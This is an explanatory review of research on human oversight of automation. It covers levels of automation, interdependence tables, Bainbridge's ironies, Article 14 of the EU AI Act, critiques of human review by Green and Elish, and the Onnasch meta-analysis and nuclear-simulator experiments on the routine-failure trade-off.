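| Judge whether it is a person | Can do it, but mistakes some foxes for people | Can do it, but less reliably in a short, dark clip | The operator can play what the camera recorded before and after (observability) |
| Judge whether the person is allowed there | Cannot do it, because it has no work schedule | Can do it with the schedule | The operator can tell the software to ignore one area until a set time (directability) |
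| Find where the person went next | Can search all 200 feeds, but loses people between cameras | Cannot search 200 feeds, but can guess the route | The operator can choose which cameras to search first (directability) and knows when the search will end (predictability) |

One version of the software might display only a clip and a score, while another provides everything in the last column. Both screen the clips in the same way and leave the choice of response to a person. A designer could easily give them the same level at every stage, even though they are very different tools for the operator.

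The third row shows this best. Suppose a contractor repairing the fence sets off 20 of the day's 100 false alarms. With the simpler version, the operator dismisses him 20 times. The other version lets the operator dismiss him once and tell the software to ignore that stretch of fence until he leaves. At ten seconds a clip, this saves about three minutes, which hardly justifies a redesign. The table is more useful for drawing attention to the risks of the instruction. The software will also ignore a burglar who climbs that stretch before the instruction expires, and an operator who comes on duty later may not know the instruction exists. So the instruction needs its own row, which should require that everybody on duty can see it and that it expires at a time they can predict. A designer deciding between level 3 and level 4 would have had no particular reason to think of these requirements.

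The ten levels partly address these matters, since the reports at levels 7 to 9 provide a kind of observability. But these reports come only after the machine has acted, and they do not show what it is about to do or why.

The method has weaknesses too. Cell entries such as "can do it" and "less reliably" compare people with machines, as the Fitts list does, so Price's problem applies to them as well. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, notes that coactive design requires data on what each party can do and on the planned workflow. These data concern one task and one product, so they are easier to collect than general laws of human performance, but somebody still has to collect them. The table also does not predict how much better the second version of the software would perform. It needed four rows for one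 small task, so a table for a whole control room would be long.

Some evidence suggests that the approach works. Johnson's team used it in a 2013 contest in which teams controlled simulated robots in a disaster, and came first. But the win could be due to the team's skill rather than the method.

Kaliardos also sees a problem with the language of teamwork. When the FAA approves an aircraft, its specialists examine what each function does, and they need unambiguous descriptions. They cannot inspect "mutual trust" or "shared understanding" as functions. FAA guidance does not even accept "situation awareness" by itself as the purpose of a cockpit display. Jonker and colleagues are open to this criticism where they call robots "interdependent teammates", but their requirements avoid it if the designer states them concretely. For example, an inspector can test whether an operator can make the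 software ignore one area until a set time.

### Airlines and drilling engineers

An FAA working group reported in 2013 that several airlines had begun with policies that defined levels of automation as a simple, rigid hierarchy. After training pilots and flying with these definitions, the airlines concluded that they had "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can switch the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management computer on and off independently. When something goes wrong in some aircraft, it may be best to disengage the autopilot and leave the autothrottle on, a combination that can't be ranked as more or less automated than the reverse. The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could use whatever combination suited the situation.

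The four stages had already replaced the single scale, which answers the objection in its simplest form. But they do not quite solve the airlines' problem. The autopilot steers and the autothrottle sets engine power, so both belong mainly to action implementation. To tell them apart, a designer needs one profile for steering and another for power. Even with only three levels at each stage, one function has 81 possible profiles, and two functions together have 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations.

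Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this reply. They accept that researchers could use several scales, divided by stage or by function, but warn that this would produce descriptions of unique cases instead of general predictions. The warning seems partly right. A designer would be unlikely to find an experiment on the exact profile that the company is considering, but could still compare two systems that differ in one cell. The airlines' experience is also limited as evidence about design, because they used levels to instruct pilots, while Parasuraman and colleagues meant theirs for equipment designers.

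The working group's other findings fit the coordination view fairly well. Investigators had cited errors in selecting an autoflight mode in 27% of the accidents it reviewed. Some airlines had pilots call out every mode change, but reports from observers on ordinary flights showed that crews could still become confused even when they made call-outs and cross-checks correctly. The crews who avoided confusion anticipated what a mode would do, and they knew and discussed more than the procedures required. They needed more than to see the current mode, which is a good reason to treat predictability as a requirement separate from observability.

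Directability was also a problem. Air traffic controllers sometimes gave instructions that the flight management computer could not easily accommodate, so pilots had to fall back on basic modes and recalculate as they went. One airline described a height restriction that crews could enter in the usual way and that looked correct at a glance but produced the wrong guidance. The working group did not test whether a different design method would have prevented any of these problems.

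Jamieson and Skraaning describe a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, at which Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, presented Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation and those of Endsley and Kaber. A technical section of the society had been discussing levels for five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who was present, asked whether he had understood correctly, Chapman answered that levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

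This is a single case, reported by two opponents of levels. It is still some evidence, because the engineers had no stake in the academic debate and had spent several meetings on the idea before giving it up.

Kaber points to car makers as a counterexample. The industry widely uses the six levels of driving automation adopted by SAE International, which sets standards for vehicles. But wide use does not show that the levels are good for design. Kaliardos counts at least 24 combinations of driving function and circumstance that the six levels compress into one list, and Jamieson and Skraaning note that the list leaves out automatic emergency braking. The standard calls its levels descriptive, not normative. Levels seem more useful to people who need a shared vocabulary, such as regulators and journalists, than to engineers who have to specify a product.

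### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, attacks an assumption behind the scale itself. On the list of ten levels, the computer gains authority only as the person loses it. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, admits that his own textbook repeated this idea. He now treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions:

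| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Surgical robots that let a surgeon cut more precisely |
| **Low human control** | Mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

He accepts that some systems belong outside the upper right cell. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people play the piano because they enjoy doing it themselves. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know that it had software that could push the nose down. Too much human control can also be deadly, so aircraft have interlocks that block reverse thrust until the wheels are on the ground.

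Shneiderman says the four stages refine the levels but keep full automation as the underlying goal. That claim is hard to reconcile with the limits that Parasuraman and colleagues set for risky decisions in air traffic control. Their stages can also describe some of his best examples, such as a surgical robot that steadies the hand, which has a high level of automation for action and a low one for decisions.

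Part of Shneiderman's argument still holds. Suppose the staff can set rules for the dispatch design in advance, such as never sending a guard alone to the fuel store. They then have more control, although the software decides and acts on each clip as automatically as before. The ten levels mainly cover consent to a particular action or a chance to stop it, so they have no place for rules of this kind. The value of such control depends on how well the staff foresee what will happen. Shneiderman's dimensions also have no units, so it is hard to tell which of two similar designs gives people more control.

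He does not side with the advocates of coactive design either. He says that computers should support human activities and are not teammates or "co-active partners". In many cases, both camps would ask for the same features, since both want people to be able to see and steer what the machine does. They would presumably disagree when the machine directs the person, for instance if the software decided the order in which the operator had to watch the clips.

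### The exchange of 2018

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on the subject in 2018, opening with a paper by Kaber. He conceded that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, but defended levels as useful and as the best that researchers could offer designers until somebody found a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a model that predicts poorly is not useful, especially where safety is at stake, and that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep it. They also disputed Kaber's description of the modelling of levels as a young field, saying it was 65 years old.

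Kaber's defence justifies using levels to describe systems but not to make predictions. A description can be useful even if it predicts nothing, but a designer with an unreliable forecast may be worse off than one who has no forecast and therefore runs a trial.

Other contributors took positions in between, which Kaber later summarised. Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classification. Miller thought that they capture some causes of good and bad performance but miss how people and machines negotiate over a task. Naikar objected that a level records who does what, whereas a flexible system depends on who *can* do what. Endsley held that levels remain useful as one factor among several. *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, a set of Endsley's slides on the same theme, presents the level as how much to automate, alongside the questions of which function to automate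 and when, and allows the level to change during the work. This is probably the most defensible position for a supporter of levels, and it gives up the claim that choosing a level is most of the design.

The framework leaves some questions unanswered. While planning highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with a single one that represents them all. They also had to decide whether one crew member should handle communication with the automation or everyone should be able to follow it. They found no useful guidance in research on levels. The same problem arises on a small scale in the control room, where someone must decide who may tell the software to ignore a stretch of fence.

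Kaber proposes using the methods in sequence. Levels and the degree of automation would help at the concept stage, when there is nothing yet to test. Coactive design would follow in detailed design, prototype trials and operation. This is sensible, but the early choice limits later design more than Kaber allows. If the company picks its screening software by level and the product accepts no instructions from operators, an interdependence table drawn up six months later can only record what is missing. The company needs at least a rough version of the table before it signs the contract.

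## Whether a person should be watching at all

Designers who use levels of automation or interdependence tables assume that someone will be in the control room, but some psychologists think nobody should have the job of waiting for rare events. European lawmakers want every high-risk AI system to have a person who can understand, override and stop it. Critics of such rules warn that a required reviewer can make a bad system look safe.

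### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient, wants to do without them, and automates whatever he or she knows how to automate. The operator is left with what may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought about supporting. Two of these tasks, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, cause most of the trouble.

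People find it hard to keep watching a system when little happens. Citing Mackworth's experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can do so for only about half an hour, and concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy is to make them keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

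Even an alert operator may be unable to check the machine. When a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it makes little sense to rely on that judgment if the company automated the decisions because human judgment was not good enough.

Taking over requires skills that watching does not maintain. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. After years of watching, the experienced operator may be a novice again, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people build and keep it only by using it. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill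 than on an ordinary day.

The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

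She proposed different remedies depending on how quickly a failure develops. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For slower failures, operators could practise by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or on a simulator. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they hardly ever intervene.

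Bainbridge still expected people to stay in control rooms, partly because some work is not worth the cost of automating and partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. She objects to particular jobs, such as waiting for a rare event. Her objection applies to whoever is supposed to notice that the software has stopped recognising people in the rain, but not to the staff in the screening design, since one in 12 of their clips shows an incident.

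### Hancock's argument about designers

Detection tends to fall as a watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and often explain it as a limit on the observer's capacity. Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, argues instead that observers are made to stare at a display by someone else and sensibly reduce their effort to suit poor conditions. He calls the decrement an iatrogenic disease, meaning one caused by a doctor's treatment, with designers in the doctor's role and responsible for no longer creating such jobs. He thinks the compulsion also helps to explain why long watches are stressful. *On The Nature Of Vigilance* makes the more moderate claim that the decrement points to such causes as much as to a limit in the observer.

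A guard who gives each of 10,000 clips slightly less attention may well be behaving sensibly, but burglars are still more likely to get past him. Hancock's explanation matters more for the choice of remedy. A better job should improve detection if guards are adapting to a bad one, but if their capacity runs out, the company has to shorten the watch or give it to a machine. The vigilance experiments provide evidence about which explanation is right. Either way, telling the guard to concentrate harder is unlikely to help much.

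### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act starts from the opposite assumption, that a high-risk system needs a human overseer. High-risk systems include AI used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of this requirement.

Under paragraph 1, providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both.

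Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The control room's software may not count as high-risk, but it can illustrate the clauses:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Know that it misses about one incident in ten, and notice if that gets worse |
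| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a clip with a low score may still show an intruder |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means a probability of 80% |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Recall a guard, or send one without an alarm |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Switch off automatic dispatch, so that staff make the calls |

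Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. It is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names, and the legislative history does not explain why. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the causes of the bias do not match the way the law divides responsibility between provider and deployer. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual but does not control how many screens the deployer gives each guard. The clause also requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias, not that they resist it.

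Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly accepts one false match in five, and they judge independently, both accept only one in 25. Most of that benefit could disappear if the second person sees the first one's verdict. EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can waive the rule for police, border and asylum authorities, although a false match can do great harm when those authorities act on it.

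Article 14 is not yet binding. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. When the European Commission proposed the amendment, it cited missing technical standards and delays in designating national authorities.

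### The reasons for having an overseer

*Better together*, a study of fairness and the AI Act, identifies three arguments for human oversight in the literature: it can reduce bias and error, it makes a natural person accountable where an AI system cannot be liable, and it brings empathy and a sense of context to the decision. The last argument has a long history in public administration. A judge or a welfare officer has to treat like cases alike but also respond to each person's circumstances, and following a fixed rule achieves only the first. Many people also find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them.

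Safety is another reason to keep people involved, since they can adapt to situations that the designers did not foresee. Hollnagel and Dekker even say that few of the usual remedies, such as training and procedures, would work at all without the variability of human performance. This supports keeping people who can adapt much more strongly than it supports having them watch a screen in case they are needed.

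### Green on oversight as false assurance

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, and Green discusses the 2021 proposal for the AI Act alongside these.

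He finds little evidence that any of the three protects people. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". Approval prompts for AI agents could encourage the same habit. Discretion helps only if people use it well. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override risk scores, but often to detain defendants whose scores supported release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. None of the documents defines "meaningful" oversight. Several recommend explaining an algorithm's output, but explanations can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong.

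Green himself reports an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening algorithm's errors. He also thinks that better methods, such as having people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice, could bring some improvement, though he calls how much an open empirical question. So the evidence supports a strong presumption against relying on reviewers, but it does not show that review always fails.

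Green's second charge is that a promise of human review lets an agency adopt an algorithm it should have rejected. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because there is no reason to use the score if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and the judge's discretion does not make it more accurate if it is allowed to.

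The control room could give customers the same false comfort. With the screening design, the company can truthfully say that a person reviews every alarm before a guard leaves. Customers would probably not guess that this review cannot increase the number of burglars caught and may reduce it. The software misses one incident in ten before anyone reviews an alarm, so perfect reviewers would leave the hit rate at 90%. Reviewers who wrongly dismissed a tenth of the real incidents they saw would lower it to 81%.

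Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency justify in writing why it suits the decision and provide experiments showing that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. Green would let only people make a decision that needs much discretion if the algorithm is untrustworthy. He would leave most of the work to a trustworthy algorithm when the decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

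### Elish on who gets the blame

An overseer also gives people somebody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of an operator who had little control over the technology.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot stopped working, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning then became misleading, because it stopped at very steep angles, where the computer treated the reading as invalid, and sounded again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American headlines concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew about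 the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

The certification rules also leave only the pilot to blame when a handover goes wrong, because they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Elish describes a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misidentified the woman, and Uber's system disabled the vehicle's own safety features while it was driving the car. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver, who may have been looking at her phone.

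Automation has made flying much safer, and Elish doesn't claim otherwise. Nor does she claim that the operators in her cases did nothing wrong. She gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, whose overdoses the press attributed to a computer error. Her cases show that people can blame the nearest operator, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often this happens.

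### Accountability and the power to stop

The disagreement is sharpest over accountability. Supporters of oversight see a benefit in having a natural person answer for the decision, and Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, since society cannot hold a machine accountable in the same way. But that person should be someone who could have changed the outcome. If the software did not show an incident to the guard on duty, the guard cannot be responsible for it, though the manager who bought the software and set its threshold perhaps can be.

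Article 14 conflicts with Bainbridge less than it may seem to, because it does not require anyone to watch continuously. A deployer could argue that an alarm and a trained person with a stop button are enough. Bainbridge would object to clause 4(a) if the overseer had to spot anomalies unaided, and to 4(e) wherever there is no safe state to stop in. The control room can switch off automatic dispatch without much harm, but the pilots of flight 447 were in trouble because they had been given full control of an aircraft in flight.

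The power to override a machine is not always a protection either. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps that the machine had started. More than a third of the uranium in the core melted. Elish notes that the operators had no direct indicator of a critical water level and had to infer it from another tank. They could already override the machine, so clause 4(d) would not have helped them, but 4(a) and 4(c), which concern understanding, might have.

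Defenders of oversight have a good reply to Green, which is that a defendant may be owed a hearing by a person even if that person decides no more accurately than the algorithm. Measuring error rates cannot refute this. But the reply does not justify rubber-stamping, because an official who approves every output in a few seconds has not given the defendant a hearing.

Green's demand for evidence may even be compatible with Article 14. If regulators read "effectively" in paragraph 1 as requiring tests with realistic overseers, the law would come close to the first stage of his proposal, but if they accept a warning in the manual as enough, the law would be an example of what he criticises.

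### The facts in dispute

Much of the rest depends on facts that somebody could establish:

- Do people detect rare failures in realistic work, and does redesigning the job help? Strong evidence that it does would favour Hancock and make continuous watching easier to defend.
- Do people and machine together do better than the machine alone? In the control room, the answer depends on whether review costs the company fewer than one incident a day.
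- Can the overseer understand the situation in the time available? A company can measure this with unannounced drills, and if the answer is no, a power of veto exists only on paper.
- Do organisations adopt worse systems when the law lets them point to a human reviewer, and do investigators blame that reviewer too readily? Green and Elish argue from individual cases. A comparison of agencies before and after an oversight rule, or a count of findings across many accident reports, would be a better test.

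## Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

Wickens's trade-off model predicts that a higher degree of automation helps when the automation works but does harm when it fails. Researchers call this the routine–failure trade-off. They also call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

### What the trade-off predicts

The prediction that more automation makes failures harder to handle is based largely on three of Parasuraman and colleagues' primary criteria: loss of skill, complacency and reduced situation awareness. Situation awareness probably declines partly because people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read.

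A loss on bad nights is not yet a reason to avoid automation. Suppose that more automation saves an amount *B* on a normal night and costs an extra *L* on a night when it fails, and that it fails on a share *p* of nights. It pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, that is, when *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If more automation saves £500 on a normal night and costs £20,000 on a night when it fails, it pays as long as it fails on fewer than 2.4% of nights, or about one in 41. So the designer needs to know how large the loss is and how it changes with the degree of automation. If losses stay near zero up to some degree of automation and then rise steeply, the designer can automate up to that point at little risk.

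"Failure" can also mean different things. The software may stop altogether, leaving staff to do its work by hand, or it may give wrong advice or fail to report a real incident. The main test of the trade-off concerns a complete stop. This is in one respect the easiest failure to handle, because the operator knows the machine has stopped.

### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They found 18 experiments, on tasks such as process control and flying, that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original reports gave the size of the effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by each result. Two conditions tied on a result unless they differed significantly.

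Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two such rankings agree. It compares the conditions in pairs. A pair is concordant if the more automated condition has the higher result and discordant if it has the lower one. In the version that allows for ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in result)

τ is +1 when two rankings agree perfectly and −1 when one reverses the other. Suppose an experiment compares three aids with different levels of automation, and people who lose the most automated aid then do worse by hand than the other two groups, who tie. All three pairs of groups differ in automation, but only two differ in performance. Both of those pairs are discordant because the group with more automation did worse, so τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.82.

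The researchers averaged these values, giving each experiment equal weight, and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after a return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 |
| Secondary task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Secondary task after a return to manual control | 3 | 0 |
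| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of automation in routine operation is well supported, with 12 of the 16 experiments finding it, three finding no relation and one finding the reverse. The loss after a return to manual control is less consistent. Five of nine experiments showed it, three showed practically no loss and one showed the opposite, but the average effect is still significantly below zero (p = 0.03).

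The other results are weaker. The test statistic for workload is negative, which means that people felt less burdened with more automation, but at −1.28 it does not reach even the lenient critical value of −1.36 that the meta-analysis lists. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Onnasch and her colleagues advised caution about this result. They counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, so this measure partly overlaps with performance.

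Ranks also don't show how large an effect is. A τ of −1 can come from an aid whose loss slows people by two seconds or from one whose loss doubles their errors. The meta-analysis therefore cannot supply the *L* that a designer needs. It may also understate the trade-off, because a small experiment that fails to detect a real loss is counted as zero. Jamieson and Skraaning have "lingering questions" about whether this way of ranking supports any conclusion about performance, workload or awareness. Their doubt seems too harsh for the routine benefit, which is large and consistent, but reasonable for the other findings.

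### A boundary between analysis and decision selection

The meta-analysis also claimed that manual recovery suffers more when aids help people to choose or carry out a response as well as to understand a situation. This would be very useful to designers if it held. In the six experiments that compared such aids with aids that only helped people to understand a situation, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual recovery, far worse than the recovery average of −0.34 for all experiments.

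Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that the danger arises mainly when automation goes from analyzing information to selecting decisions. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and acting wherever manual recovery is a serious concern. They also doubted the popular advice that a medium degree of automation is best, since each increase seemed to add some risk. In the control room, the most dangerous step would be the one from the screening design to the dispatch design.

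But the −0.90 rests on only two experiments, the only ones of the six that measured manual recovery. They gave values of −0.82 and −1, and both came from the same group in Berlin, to which Onnasch and Manzey belonged. Without them, the average over the remaining seven experiments shrinks from −0.34 to −0.17 and no longer differs significantly from zero. Leaving out two of the most favourable results will weaken almost any average, so the loss may still be real, but the evidence for it depends heavily on these two experiments.

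### The Berlin experiment

One of the two is *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), in which 56 engineering students trained to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system regulates oxygen, cabin pressure and temperature by itself until something breaks, such as when a valve sticks. The operator then has to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand during the minute the repair takes. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears.

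The students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no help. The others had aids that took over successively more of the work:

| Aid | What it did when a fault occurred |
|---|---|
| Analysis aid | Named the cause |
| Selection aid | Named the cause and listed the necessary actions |
| Implementation aid | Did the same and, if the student confirmed, carried out the actions |

The experiment had five 40-minute blocks, and all the groups had to deal with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. The three aided groups had their aids in blocks 2 to 4 and worked without them again in block 5.

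The aids improved performance while they worked. Correct diagnoses rose from 81–86% to about 100% in the aided groups, compared with 91% in the group without help. Students with the implementation aid found faults in 20.9 seconds on average, while the other two aided groups took about 28 seconds. This difference is a little odd because all three aids gave the same diagnosis. Students with the implementation aid apparently accepted it faster, and they spent less time checking it than those with the analysis aid. Oxygen was also out of range for less time in their group, 103 seconds compared with around 140.

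After the aids were gone, the groups still diagnosed faults about equally well, and faster than in the first block. The only loss was in controlling the oxygen level, where students who had used the implementation aid did slightly worse than in block 1, while those who had used the analysis or selection aid improved. Manzey and colleagues pooled the analysis and selection groups and compared them with the implementation group. The difference was just significant (F(1, 38) = 4.46, p < 0.05), and they described the indications as weak.

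Two groups tied and the third did worse, which is the pattern in the Kendall's tau example above and produces the −0.82 that the meta-analysis recorded for this experiment. Students with the selection aid recovered as well as those with the analysis aid, so the loss did not appear at the claimed boundary between those two stages. It appeared one stage later, with the implementation aid, in the one skill that only that aid had taken over. The result fits at least as well with a simpler rule, that people do not improve at tasks they stop doing.

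At the end of block 4, the aids failed in another way, giving a wrong diagnosis for a seventh fault. Six of the 14 students with the analysis aid followed it, as did seven with the selection aid and five with the implementation aid. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students found the real cause. Students with an aid were therefore much more likely to misdiagnose the fault, but the degree of automation made no significant difference. With groups this small, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

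Other experiments did find that wrong advice does more damage when the machine does more of the work. Sarter and Schroeder gave airline pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Manzey and colleagues report that both aids improved decisions when they were right but made them worse than no aid when they were wrong, especially the aid that recommended a response. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found much the same for military command decisions. The meta-analysis's −0.34 covers only complete breakdowns, so it leaves out the pilots' errors. This omission matters because the pilot study is one of the few experiments with professionals.

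An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, on nearly the same life-support task, found the reverse of the trade-off. One group used an aid that acted on its own unless someone vetoed it. This group recovered better after a breakdown, apparently because its members had spent more time checking the diagnoses. But the veto gave them a fixed interval for checking, which the other group did not have. The result may therefore reflect time pressure more than the degree of automation.

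### Licensed nuclear operators

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, only two of the four experiments in the meta-analysis that did not use students tested people on something close to their own work. These were the icing experiment and one by Metzger and Parasuraman with air traffic controllers. Only the second measured a return to manual control, and it found no effect of the degree of automation on that or anything else it measured. There was therefore hardly any evidence about how professionals recover from a breakdown.

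*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room of a nuclear power plant. Licensed crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, while a computer system guided them through the steps. The computer system had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones, and there were eight crews in each experimental condition. At one point a valve failed to close, and the crews had to notice this and deal with it.

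More automation did not worsen the crews' response to the valve or reduce their workload. Their situation awareness went up, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had already reported the statistics in their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The effect on awareness was only just significant (F(3, 63) = 2.68, p = 0.05).

The slides describe three other studies. In an experiment in a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but their degree of automation had no effect on failures, awareness or workload. This looks like the benefit in the trade-off without the drawback. However, the participants worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the procedure system. They are described as mostly engineers on one slide and as licensed operators on another. The reported statistic, F(2, 10) = 6.80, also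 implies a very small sample, in which a loss could easily have gone undetected.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Experts identified 17 times when the operators had probably lost track of what was happening. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these and concluded that the losses they had expected were absent. But the level of automation was high throughout, so the study cannot show what effect less automation would have had.

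The remaining study, from 1998, suggests that the degree of automation can be hard to measure. Jamieson and Skraaning went back to six realistic scenarios and tried to calculate how automated each one was from the number and duration of automatic and manual actions. Different formulas could produce almost any ranking. The conditions in the meta-analysis could be ranked because experimenters had designed them to differ in degree of automation. In a real plant with hundreds of automatic devices, it may be unclear which of two situations is more automated, and in that case the trade-off can't be used to predict how they will differ.

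### The reply of 2020

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation). They welcomed a realistic test but argued that this was not really one.

The trade-off concerns failures of the automation that people rely on, but in the simulator the procedure system kept working and a valve in the plant stuck. A system designed to help crews with faults may well help with this one, and a more automated version may help more. This objection is convincing, and it removes most of the force of the result on failures. The experiment is still useful for understanding monitoring, where faults usually occur in the watched process and only exceptionally in the software. The equivalent in the control room would be a burglar on a night when the software works. The objection also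 doesn't weaken the finding on awareness, since under the trade-off awareness should fall even while the automation is working.

Awareness was measured in an unusual way, with a questionnaire that asked the operators which of the plant's parameters had been important. Wickens and colleagues rightly object that someone can know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open, so the questionnaire left out the part of situation awareness that matters most when something fails. They also suspect that it partly measured general knowledge of the plant. This is less persuasive, because the crews worked with more than one version of the system, and their general knowledge is unlikely to have changed with the version. Jamieson and Skraaning defended the questionnaire because it had detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. The operators' awareness of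 which parameters were important therefore probably did improve, but their awareness of the plant's current state may not have.

**The operators' own ratings support the trade-off.** The crews reported more trouble staying in the loop when the procedures were more automated (F(3, 63) = 5.12), and this effect was clearer than the one on awareness. The 2018 slides label this result as support for the lumberjack model, but in the article Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that "our results fail to provide any support" for it, which is too strong. Ratings by experienced operators are evidence, though only of what they noticed. It is unknown whether they would have coped worse without the procedure system, because nobody switched it off.

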